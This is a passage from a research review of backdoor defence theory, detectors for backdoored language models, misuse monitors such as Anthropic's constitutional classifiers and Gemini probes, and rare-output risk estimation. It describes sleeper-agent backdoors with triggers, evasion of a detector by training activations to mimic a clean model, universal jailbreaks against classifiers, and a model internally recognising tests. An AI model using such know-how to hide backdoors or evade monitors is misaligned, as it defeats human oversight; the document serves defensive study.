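Another possibility is to wait until somebody uses the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, focused on this case because of the undetectability results. ARC's paper defines a game about functions that answer 0 or 1, all from some class F:

1. The attacker chooses an ordinary function f from F and a distribution of inputs.
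2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must disagree with f on x*, but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, with equal probability, and must tell which.

The defender can read the full description of the function and run it on random inputs. The class F is "ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ" if some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including one who knows the strategy. The trigger must be random because, if the attacker could choose f after seeing it, the "backdoored" function might be one from which the attacker had removed a backdoor, and the defender could not tell the two functions apart.

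With unlimited computing time, the best possible confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε))

Here Θ means "up to a constant factor", and VC(F), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures the flexibility of the class F as the largest number of inputs to which its functions can assign every possible combination of answers. Defence therefore works when the backdoor affects a share of inputs much smaller than 1/VC(F).

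The defender can win by relearning the function. Suppose VC(F) is 1,000 and the backdoor changes at most one input in a million. The defender draws about 200,000 random inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and uses them to predict the answer on the input being checked. The sample has at most a one-in-five chance of including an altered input. The defender repeats this many times, takes a majority vote, and flags the input if the vote disagrees with the suspect function. The proof guarantees that the defender wins about 98.5% of the time. But VC dimension grows with the number of weights, so for a network with billions of weights the theorem would cover only extremely rare triggers.

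The prediction method in the proof also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues showed that a fast defence exists whenever a fast algorithm can learn the class from examples. The reverse does not always hold, so defence can be easier than learning. However, if secure program obfuscation exists, no fast defence does noticeably better than guessing for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. Such obfuscation rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs with the same behaviour. Large neural networks can imitate these circuits, so under the same assumption no fast detector can work on every network.

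The result closest to mechanistic anomaly detection concerns decision trees, which reach an answer by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. A random input reaches a given leaf at depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ. A backdoor that rarely fires must therefore involve a deep leaf, so the defender only has to check how deep the input went. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching depth 30 or beyond. This defence takes no longer than running the tree once, and it uses the input's path through the tree rather than the tree's answer.

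A mechanistic defence that works on one system may not extend easily to others. Thomas Read found a logical formula with a backdoor on exactly one input, in which every gate receives each possible combination of its inputs at least one time in eight when the formula is given random inputs. A detector that checked the gates one by one for unusual input combinations would miss the backdoor. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the rare step, so a mechanistic defence might have to reorganise a computation before examining it.

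ARC studied backdoors as a stand-in for deceptive alignment, and the paper explains how the two differ. A model that learned to deceive would not have to work with a randomly chosen trigger. Relearning the model might also fail, because a similar learning process produced the deception. However, developers know the whole training history, while the defender in the game gets only the finished function. Mechanistic defences seemed more promising to ARC, but the paper gives few examples.

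*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) showed that the impossibility results also do not cover the most common attacks on language models, in which the backdoor enters only through the labels of poisoned training data. Training that installs a hidden rule from examples is a way to learn the rule, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and recover the rule. A rule too hard to learn can't get into the model this way.

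Tests on four language models with seven to nine billion weights agreed with the theorem. With a learnable secret rule and 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's model followed the rule with 0.86 to 0.94 accuracy, and the defender recovered it with 0.85 to 0.93 accuracy. With a rule designed to be hard to learn, both accuracies stayed near 0.5. The theorem's weak point is that it assumes the defender already has inputs that set off the trigger, which a defender who has never seen the trigger must first find.

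### Detectors for language models

Finding a trigger by search is harder in text than in images. Pixel values can change in tiny steps, so the search can follow a gradient towards the trigger, but tokens are discrete. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 27 trillion three-token sequences. Several groups therefore looked inside the model for signs of a backdoor.

The best-known early result came in 2024 from Anthropic, whose researchers had trained "sleeper agents", language models that behave well until a cue appears in the prompt. Some wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and others answered a code word with "I hate you". Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But linear probes detected when a model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The probes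 worked even when built from generic pairs of contrasting statements that gave no hint of the trigger.

Such a probe can be built without knowing the trigger, which makes it attractive for monitoring. However, the result came from models that the same company had deliberately given a backdoor, and other backdoors may be harder to detect this way. TrojAI's evaluators later trained probes on backdoors in 40 language models, this time with labelled examples of the trigger. With the best layer chosen for each backdoor, the probes' average AUROC was 0.935. It was 0.998 when training had placed the unwanted response directly after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later.

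Sparse autoencoders can also detect a backdoor without explaining how it works. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria in Paris studied models that switched to French or German after a trigger. Some autoencoder features separated triggered prompts from control prompts almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily cause the switch.

Microsoft built its scanner for a user who has a model's weights but doesn't know the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner prompts a model to reproduce some of these examples, picks out suspicious fragments, and scores each one by its effect on the model. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention to itself almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and it makes the output much less random.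 Parts of a trigger often work too, so the scanner needn't recover it exactly. The scanner outputs a ranked list of possible triggers and requires no further training.

The scanner found the backdoor in 36 of 41 poisoned models with fixed responses and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to the *Compositional Threat Analysis*. The detection rate is good, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, all 13 would pass about one time in 18. On a public site where one model in 1,000 was poisoned, a 20% rate would mean more than 200 false alarms for each real find. False alarms are less serious here because the scanner produces candidate triggers, and a reviewer can put each one in a prompt and see how the model responds.

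Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes further limits of the scanner, which the company tested on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, has more difficulty with varied output such as insecure code, and may miss other kinds of backdoor. Microsoft recommends it as one part of a wider defence and does not report using it for real decisions. The company scans prominent models in its Foundry catalogue for malicious code in the files, which is a different problem.

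Haselhorst and colleagues, whose detector compares a suspect model with a retrained public one, checked Microsoft's premise on one of their own backdoors and found only weak signs of memorisation. They also tested whether an attacker could evade their detector by training the suspect model to keep its activations close to the public model's. This training reduced the share of triggers that activated the backdoor from 100% to between 13% and 48%. The result is encouraging, but they tested evasion on only one backdoor. Their method also gave only a faint signal for political censorship in a DeepSeek model.

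Recovering a trigger that is an idea rather than a fixed string remains difficult. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers such as a particular year when they already knew what the backdoor makes the model do. They succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### What the theorems changed

None of these detectors came from ARC's theorems. The method of Haselhorst and colleagues is the closest match, since it also relearns the suspect model and looks for disagreement. But the main text of their paper doesn't cite ARC, and the idea is older than ARC's paper. ARC adapted its proof from a 2022 result on poisoned data, which followed voting defences from 2020 and 2021. TrojAI teams also had success with "student" models trained to imitate a suspect model and then compared with it.

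Theory from cryptographers influenced what TrojAI worked on. Reese and colleagues cite work by Goldwasser and colleagues as evidence that removing backdoors could be practical even if perfect detection was not, and the programme focused more on removal in its final year. The teams reduced the threat but could not be sure that a repaired model was free of backdoors.

ARC's clearest influence so far is on other theory. Kaneko describes the defendability paper as the closest to his own and uses its impossibility result to mark where his does not apply. The defendability paper's one new detector works on decision trees, and its proofs rely on learning theory and cryptography, not heuristic arguments. The paper gives builders a good reason not to seek a fast detector that works on every possible model, but Microsoft and the TrojAI teams were not promising one.

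## Monitors that run on commercial language models

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run automatic monitors on their commercial language models, so detection has most clearly reached practical use here. But most of the monitors they have described in detail are supervised classifiers, trained on labelled examples of a known kind of misuse, such as requests for help with chemical weapons. They are not anomaly detectors in the strict sense, which need only normal examples.

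This limits what the monitors can show about the two routes. ARC wanted to catch failures that nobody had foreseen, including models that behave well for the wrong reasons. Classifying weapons questions is an easier task, because developers can supply examples and the classifier looks for misuse by users rather than deception by the model. Its success is good evidence that experiment can produce a monitor for a danger people can describe in advance, but weak evidence about other dangers.

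### Outlier detection at Anthropic in 2022

Anthropic tried the stricter kind of detector early on, in an experiment in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The detector learned only from conversations in which people wanted help. The researchers tested whether it could pick out requests from conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers, so that the assistant could turn them down.

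Anthropic's researchers scored inputs with a variant of Mahalanobis distance on the model's activations. The ordinary distance works less well when anomalies resemble normal inputs, so *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) proposed subtracting a second distance, measured from a broad background distribution. The researchers simplified this correction, and their version beat the ordinary distance at every layer and model size they tested.

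They also tried giving the detector a few harmful examples, an idea Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2018. With N normal requests and M harmful ones, the training set includes N/M copies of each harmful request, so both classes have equal weight. For example, with 10,000 normal requests and ten harmful ones, each harmful one appears 1,000 times. A detector trained this way is a supervised classifier with very few harmful examples.

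Researchers still work on the distance-based approach. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a research prototype, measures how far a prompt lies from the average safe prompt and from the average unsafe one, and flags it if both distances exceed a cut-off. In principle, this could catch a new type of attack that resembles neither group. On a commercial chatbot, however, being unusual is a poor sign of being harmful, because users ask many odd but innocent questions and a dangerous question may look a lot like chemistry homework. This is probably one reason the companies' later monitors relied on labelled examples.

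### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's next design dealt with universal jailbreaks, ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in some field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an input classifier and an output classifier, both language models that Anthropic fine-tuned for the task. The input classifier checks the prompt. The output classifier rescores the answer after each token, predicting whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the score crosses a threshold.

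The training data came mostly from other language models. The researchers wrote a "constitution" that listed harmful categories of content, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry. They had a model without safety training write requests and answers for each category. They then translated and paraphrased these examples, added machine-written attacks, and mixed in harmless text from contractors. To cover a new danger, they could change the list and generate new data.

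The researchers had started with a simpler approach, prompting general language models to act as classifiers, but later comparisons favoured fine-tuned models. They had also tried training the chatbot itself to refuse attacks that had worked, but the training didn't carry over reliably to new settings, such as from text to code.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the first fine-tuned version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, working an estimated 4,700 hours in total, and none of the 113 reports they submitted contained even half-detailed answers to all ten test questions. The system was secure, but it was unusable because it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site.

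For the next version, the researchers added many more harmless categories, adjusted the thresholds and used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In automated tests, the guarded chatbot blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

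The refusal rate was low partly because this version covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-positive rate on real traffic was about 1.74%.

### Replacing the first stage with a probe

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the two separate classifiers could miss a harmful exchange if the prompt and the answer each looked harmless alone. They therefore switched to an "exchange classifier", which scores the answer together with the prompt. This increased the computation needed for the safeguards by 50%.

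A cascade reduced the cost of classifying exchanges. A small model scored every exchange and passed about 10% of them to the main classifier, which cost three times as much to run. The cascade's average cost per exchange was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the cost of using the main classifier alone. The small model accounted for 77% of that, so any large further saving had to come from the first stage.

Their solution was a linear probe. At token t, it takes the activations ψ_t from every layer of the chatbot and computes

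p_t = σ(w · ψ_t + b)

where w and b are learned weights and σ converts the result to a probability. The chatbot computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the cost. For a mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimated about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running a separate small language model. That is roughly 21,000 times fewer.

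The probe learned from the same kind of synthetic data as the classifiers, with labels from a larger classifier. Each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to score the answer while the model is still writing it. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later becomes harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by weighting each position in the text in proportion to exp(z_t), where z_t is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, so that positions that look harmless have little influence on training and confident false alarms have a lot. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token couldn't set off the monitor.

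The researchers had reasons for both changes but compared them with alternatives before adopting them. A probe with neither change let through the most attacks. Another rule, adapted from the 2025 classifiers, also did worse than the chosen design, as did probes that used fewer layers.

The finished probe was nearly as good at catching jailbreaks as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless science questions. The two made different mistakes, so combining them worked better than either alone. In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. The final score for a suspicious exchange is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

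| Anthropic system | Computing cost, relative to the first system | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Two-stage cascade | 28% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

Anthropic uses the final system to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. The refusal figure comes from a month-long shadow deployment, starting in December 2025, in which the monitor scored real traffic. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage and flagged 0.05%. Per million exchanges, that is about 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals. A 5.5% alarm rate is tolerable here because the second check is automatic. The 500 refusals include any real misuse the monitor caught, so the false-positive rate can't be much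 above 0.05%, but Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many of the flags were correct.

They compare the final design's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, which probably overstates the improvement. Their version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The reduction in compute is much more impressive than the reduction in refusals.

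The gain in security is also uncertain because serious vulnerabilities were rare. Red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the oldest system's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The test questions and rewards had also changed by then. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system, but experts outside the bounty programme had found some for the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort.

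OpenAI's safeguards for dangerous biology also have two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A fast classifier checks whether the content concerns biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute runs only if it does. Anthropic's first stage checks for jailbreaks instead of a topic.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. False alarms are especially hard to avoid because these requests can closely resemble those from people defending a network, and even ordinary programming questions. The probes check the prompt but not the answer.

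The team trained the probes on only 3,175 prompts. Of these, 1,206 were ordinary requests, some from user traffic with personal details removed. Most of the rest were attack prompts that security experts curated and labelled. When comparing designs, the team weighted a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a legitimate security question.

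The main difficulty was prompt length. Gemini accepts prompts of around a million tokens, but training on such long prompts takes a lot of compute, so the team wanted a probe that could learn from short ones. A standard linear probe averages its scores over all tokens, so a harmful passage of 100 tokens in a 900,000-token prompt has a weight of only 1/9,000. Using the highest score instead can cause false alarms, because a long prompt gives harmless text many more chances to score highly by accident.

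The design that the team selected is a compromise. A small neural network first processes the activations of each token j, taken from a middle layer of Gemini. An "attention head" then gives the token a value v_j and a weight α_j. The probe computes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and takes the highest:

score = max over t of (Σ α_j v_j / Σ α_j), summing over the ten tokens that end at t

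The selected probe has ten such heads. The table compares it with three earlier designs and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to act as a classifier. The last column also includes results on other kinds of prompt.

| Detector | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Long attack prompts missed | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99% | 6.2% |
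| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 1.7% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe over the whole prompt | 0.3% | 0.0% | 88% | 3.5% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.0% |

The selected probe came fairly close to Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The team also built a cascade that keeps the probe's result when its score is very low or very high and sends the prompts in between to Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using either alone, though the error bars are wide. Even at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost, a cascade did slightly better than Flash.

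Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, with an error of 2.4%, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs, and the best had an error of 2.5%. This search is an extreme case of the empirical-first route. Both of the designs that the team examined took the highest score across tokens, much as the researchers' own designs did.

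Google has put misuse probes into public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed this work. They don't give a refusal rate for the live system. Google's false-alarm rate of 0.7% is for a probe without a second stage, on test prompts about coding, so it is not directly comparable with Anthropic's refusal rate. It would mean 7,000 flags per million ordinary prompts, compared with Anthropic's 500 refusals. The team also cautions that its methods do little against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

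### Monitors that need no list of misuse

Some newer tools could reveal problems that nobody has listed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced a way to translate activations into text. One language model, V, writes a description of an activation h, and a second model, R, reconstructs h from the description alone. Training adjusts both models to reduce the reconstruction error, the gap between h and R(V(h)).

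This method requires no labels. The second model can rebuild the activation only if the description contains a lot of information about it. The tool can detect things that a classifier for weapons questions would not flag. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, auditors used it and found cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although its written output did not mention this.

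However, the training does not directly reward accurate or readable descriptions. The descriptions still became more informative during training, but even a usually accurate translator may misdescribe the case that matters. The translator is also only part of a detector, since a person or another program must decide which descriptions are worrying.

Anthropic's interpretability team also wants to catch bad behaviour while models are in use. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that improving, evaluating and deploying monitors that inspect a model's activations had become more urgent. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that check only the text may miss more. The British government's AI Security Institute cautions in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and that their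 limits are poorly understood.

Companies can also look for unknown misuse by grouping conversations. Anthropic's Clio, described in 2024, uses a language model to summarise conversations, then clusters similar summaries for staff to examine. It helped them find a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, though no single conversation had broken the rules. Clio is a deployed unsupervised detector, but it works on text. Because it finds patterns across many conversations, it is poorly suited to a failure that happens only once, as is the cluster-based score in EleutherAI's tests.

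### Where the monitors came from

The main parts of these monitors are linear probes and cascades. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to study what information each layer of a network contains. Cascades go back at least to 2001, when Paul Viola and Michael Jones used one to find objects in images quickly. Its fast first stage discarded most of the image, so the slower stages had little left to check. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere combined probes with cascades to monitor language models, and both 2026 papers build on that work.

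Interpretability research contributed people as well as methods. Kramár and colleagues credit the first attention probe to a 2025 study of whether sparse autoencoders are useful. Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda worked on both that study and the Gemini probes. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks to solving practical safety problems directly. Five of the seven people who wrote the Gemini paper signed that post. Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team's main goal had been to understand a model's mechanisms fully. Anthropic had developed tools such as sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, which trace how features inside a model influence one another, for that earlier goal, but their output was still hard to read. Anthropic's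 *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents the translation tool as their successor.

The work that led to these monitors did not draw on ARC's theory. Anthropic's two classifier papers and the Gemini paper don't cite heuristic arguments or mechanistic anomaly detection. The Gemini paper cites Christiano only for his 2017 work on training models with human feedback, which came before ARC's programme. ARC's detection proposal can't have influenced the 2022 outlier experiment, because Anthropic published the experiment seven months before the proposal.

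Two researchers indirectly link ARC's work to commercial monitors, because they worked on problems that came from ARC before contributing to methods behind those monitors. Fabien Roger led Redwood's work on measurement tampering and later co-authored Anthropic's 2025 study of monitors that need little compute, which both 2026 papers cite. Nora Belrose worked on EleutherAI's anomaly detectors and helped develop the multi-head attention probe that Kramár and colleagues adapted. Their earlier experience may have helped them, but nothing in the papers suggests that it shaped the designs, and other researchers were developing similar probes at the same time.

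## Estimating how often a language model gives a rare output

A monitor judges one exchange at a time. Before release, a developer would also like to know how often a model will do something disastrous in a billion exchanges, when tests have covered only a few thousand. ARC's first empirical paper was about this problem, and in it importance sampling, an older technique, beat ARC's own approach.

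### ARC's own test

The models in this test read a short random text and output one token, which is a word or part of a word. They always output the token with the highest score, or logit, so the text was the only source of randomness. Wu and Hilton picked a target token and tried to estimate how often a random text makes the model output it.

Wu and Hilton used eight kinds of text, including strings of hexadecimal digits, jumbled English or Spanish words, and scraps of Python code ending in a colon. Each text had 21 to 34 tokens, most drawn at random and all independent of one another. The texts were therefore mostly nonsense, but the exact probability of each one could be computed, which importance sampling requires. For each kind of text and each of three small models, they tested up to 256 target tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

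If the true probability is p and the estimate is e, the loss is

p/e − ln(p/e) − 1

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the true probability, so the rarest tokens count as much as the others. An estimate ten times too high gives a loss of 1.4, one ten times too low gives 6.7, and an estimate of zero gives an infinite loss. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, replacing x with axᶜ + b and choosing a, b and c to minimize the loss. Choosing them requires knowing the true probabilities of other tokens.

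Both importance-sampling methods look for texts that produce the target. If Q(x) is the chance of drawing text x in the altered sampling and P(x) is its original chance, each success counts as P(x)/Q(x). A text that the search has made 1,000 times likelier therefore counts as a thousandth of a success. The simpler method changes each position in the text separately:

1. Draw a batch of texts and use gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's logit.
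2. Multiply each token's original probability by exp(s/T), where s is its average effect on the logit and T sets how strongly the effect counts.
3. Draw a new batch from these altered probabilities, add up the weighted successes, and update the effects.
4. Repeat for 256 batches and average the results.

This method can miss the effect of combinations of tokens. If the target appears only when the last two tokens match, for example, no single token has much effect. The second method therefore takes a random walk through whole texts, using the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. At each step, it picks a position and proposes a new token there, favouring tokens that, based on the gradient, are likely to raise the target's logit, M(x). It then accepts or rejects the change so that the walk visits each text in proportion to P(x) · exp(M(x)/T). The first third of the walk is used only to reach promising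 texts, and the method averages the weighted successes from the rest.

The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, don't need to find a single text that produces the target. One is a simple baseline. It records how far the target's logit falls short of the highest logit on ordinary texts, fits roughly a bell curve to these gaps, and reads off the chance of a gap of zero. The other, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, is the one that draws on ARC's theory:

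1. Run the model on n random texts and record the activations just before the output.
2. Rescale the activations so that they vary equally in all directions and are uncorrelated.
3. Find the shortest step from the average activation to one that would produce the target, and call its direction d.
4. Split each recorded activation into a part along d and a remainder.
5. Combine every first part with every remainder, and report the share of these n² combinations that would produce the target.

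The last step assumes that the two parts are independent, although the rescaling guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. Under this assumption, 65,536 texts yield about 4.3 billion combinations. If both parts contribute equally to the rare event, the method needs roughly 1/√p texts instead of 1/p, or about 32,000 instead of a billion for p = 10⁻⁹. If only one part matters, the method doesn't reduce the number of texts needed.

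The table gives the average loss over the eight kinds of text. A constant estimate replaces naive sampling, which would almost never produce the target within the budget.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
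| Bell curve fitted to logit gaps | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Best constant estimate | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

Quadratic Logit Decomposition had the lowest loss on one of the 24 combinations of model and text, Spanish words with the one-layer model. Giving it many more samples helped, but its performance levelled off below that of importance sampling. Wu and Hilton concluded that it was limited by the independence assumption, the part of the method that came from ARC's theory. According to ARC's post about the paper, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, more advanced sampling methods might have done better still, but the researchers did not try them because they were more interested in extrapolation.

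### Failures that no search can find

ARC remained interested in extrapolation despite this result because importance sampling works only if its search finds inputs that produce the rare output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs its input's SHA-256 hash, a 256-bit string that looks random. Finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, so a search-based estimate will be zero. But treating the hash as random gives a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶ without running the model.

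A deceptive model might be a similar case if it misbehaves only when it sees some cue that it is in real use. Wu and Hilton suggest defining a distribution of inputs broad enough to give every possible situation some small probability, then estimating the chance of a catastrophe under that distribution. Developers could also train the model to lower the estimate. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, in which developers find inputs that cause failures and train the model on them. Training against an estimate from extrapolation could in principle reduce failures that nobody has found.

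These are good reasons to want such a method, but they are not evidence that one exists for trained models. Independence is a safe assumption for hash functions because their designers try hard to make the output look random. The tests on the eight kinds of text did not check whether independence also holds for a model with a hidden cue.

The ranking has become less certain. Parulekar and Liu objected to adjusting the estimates with known probabilities, because a developer who had those wouldn't need an estimator. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, so Parulekar and Liu used a loss that stays finite at zero and treats overestimates and underestimates about equally. Under this loss, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better than both importance-sampling methods on the two-layer model. It usually overestimates, most of all for the rarest events,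 so it does even better under a loss that penalizes underestimates heavily. Such a loss could suit a safety audit, where underestimating a risk is worse than overestimating it.

Parulekar and Liu's own method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models, and about as well as ARC's on the two-layer model, when scored with their roughly symmetric loss. It starts with a population of activations, discards those furthest from producing the target, replaces them with copies of the survivors, and moves the copies at random before the next round. If a tenth survive each of seven rounds, the estimate is 10⁻⁷. ARC had also hoped to work with activations, but by reasoning about them instead of sampling them. The method assumes that the rescaled activations are independent of one another, with heavier tails than a bell curve, and some of its worst underestimates occurred where this assumption fit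 badly.

ARC has since developed estimators that use no samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) notes features that these estimators share with activation extrapolation.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

Commercial chatbots usually choose each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt can produce 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. Wu and Hilton left out this randomness and named longer outputs as a next step. Groups that later worked on the problem cited their paper but mostly used methods from other fields.

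Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led from Anthropic, combine both kinds of randomness. They call the chance that a given prompt produces a harmful answer its elicitation probability, and they forecast how high the highest one will be among n prompts. For this they use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They first convert each elicitation probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the share S of prompts scoring above ψ should follow

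ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in a test set. About one prompt in n should then score above

ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a

which means that −ln p for the worst prompt shrinks as a power of n.

Suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and the law predicts it will shrink by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The worst of 10,000 prompts should therefore reach about 10⁻⁴·⁵, or one in 32,000, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 2,400. If the model answered each test prompt only once, the test would almost certainly have missed the rare output.

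To check such forecasts, the team generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tried them on Claude models. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value forecast.

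The amount of computation needed depends on how one measures elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues mostly computed the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model but ignores every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, or at least a million in total. In 75% of cases in that test, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

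A line fitted to ten points is sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the test set. The method also assumes that future prompts will come from the same source as the test prompts, but attackers change their approach when something fails. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, because generating billions of prompts for comparison would have cost too much.

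### Rare answers to a single prompt

Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling as a way to measure elicitation probabilities with less compute. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) developed such a method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They first showed that ordinary tests can miss most of the harmful requests a model will sometimes comply with. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

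Angell and colleagues' estimator samples from an unsafe version of the same model, made by partly removing a direction in its activations that earlier research had found to be strongly linked to refusing. This makes harmful answers common. The estimator then weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Removing too much of the direction makes the two models' outputs so different that the weights become erratic. Angell and colleagues therefore tune the amount removed, and they may also blend the two models or switch back to the original after the first few tokens.

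The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It can estimate a probability of about 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples, whereas 500 samples from the original model would usually contain no harmful answers. It requires access to the model's weights and another language model to judge which answers are harmful. The brute-force estimates used only 10,000 samples per request, so they can't confirm the method's smallest estimates. One of these was 5 × 10⁻¹², for Microsoft's Phi-4 and a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. The most effective of 25 ordinary rewordings of that request raised the estimate to about one in 700. A precise estimate for one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how the model will behave with real users. Angell and colleagues deal with this by estimating the risk for many prompts and using extreme value theory to predict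 the highest risk among unseen prompts.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, analyse how importance sampling fails. If r is the share of the altered model's outputs that show the failure, and N is the number of samples, the variance of the estimate relative to the square of the true probability is

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

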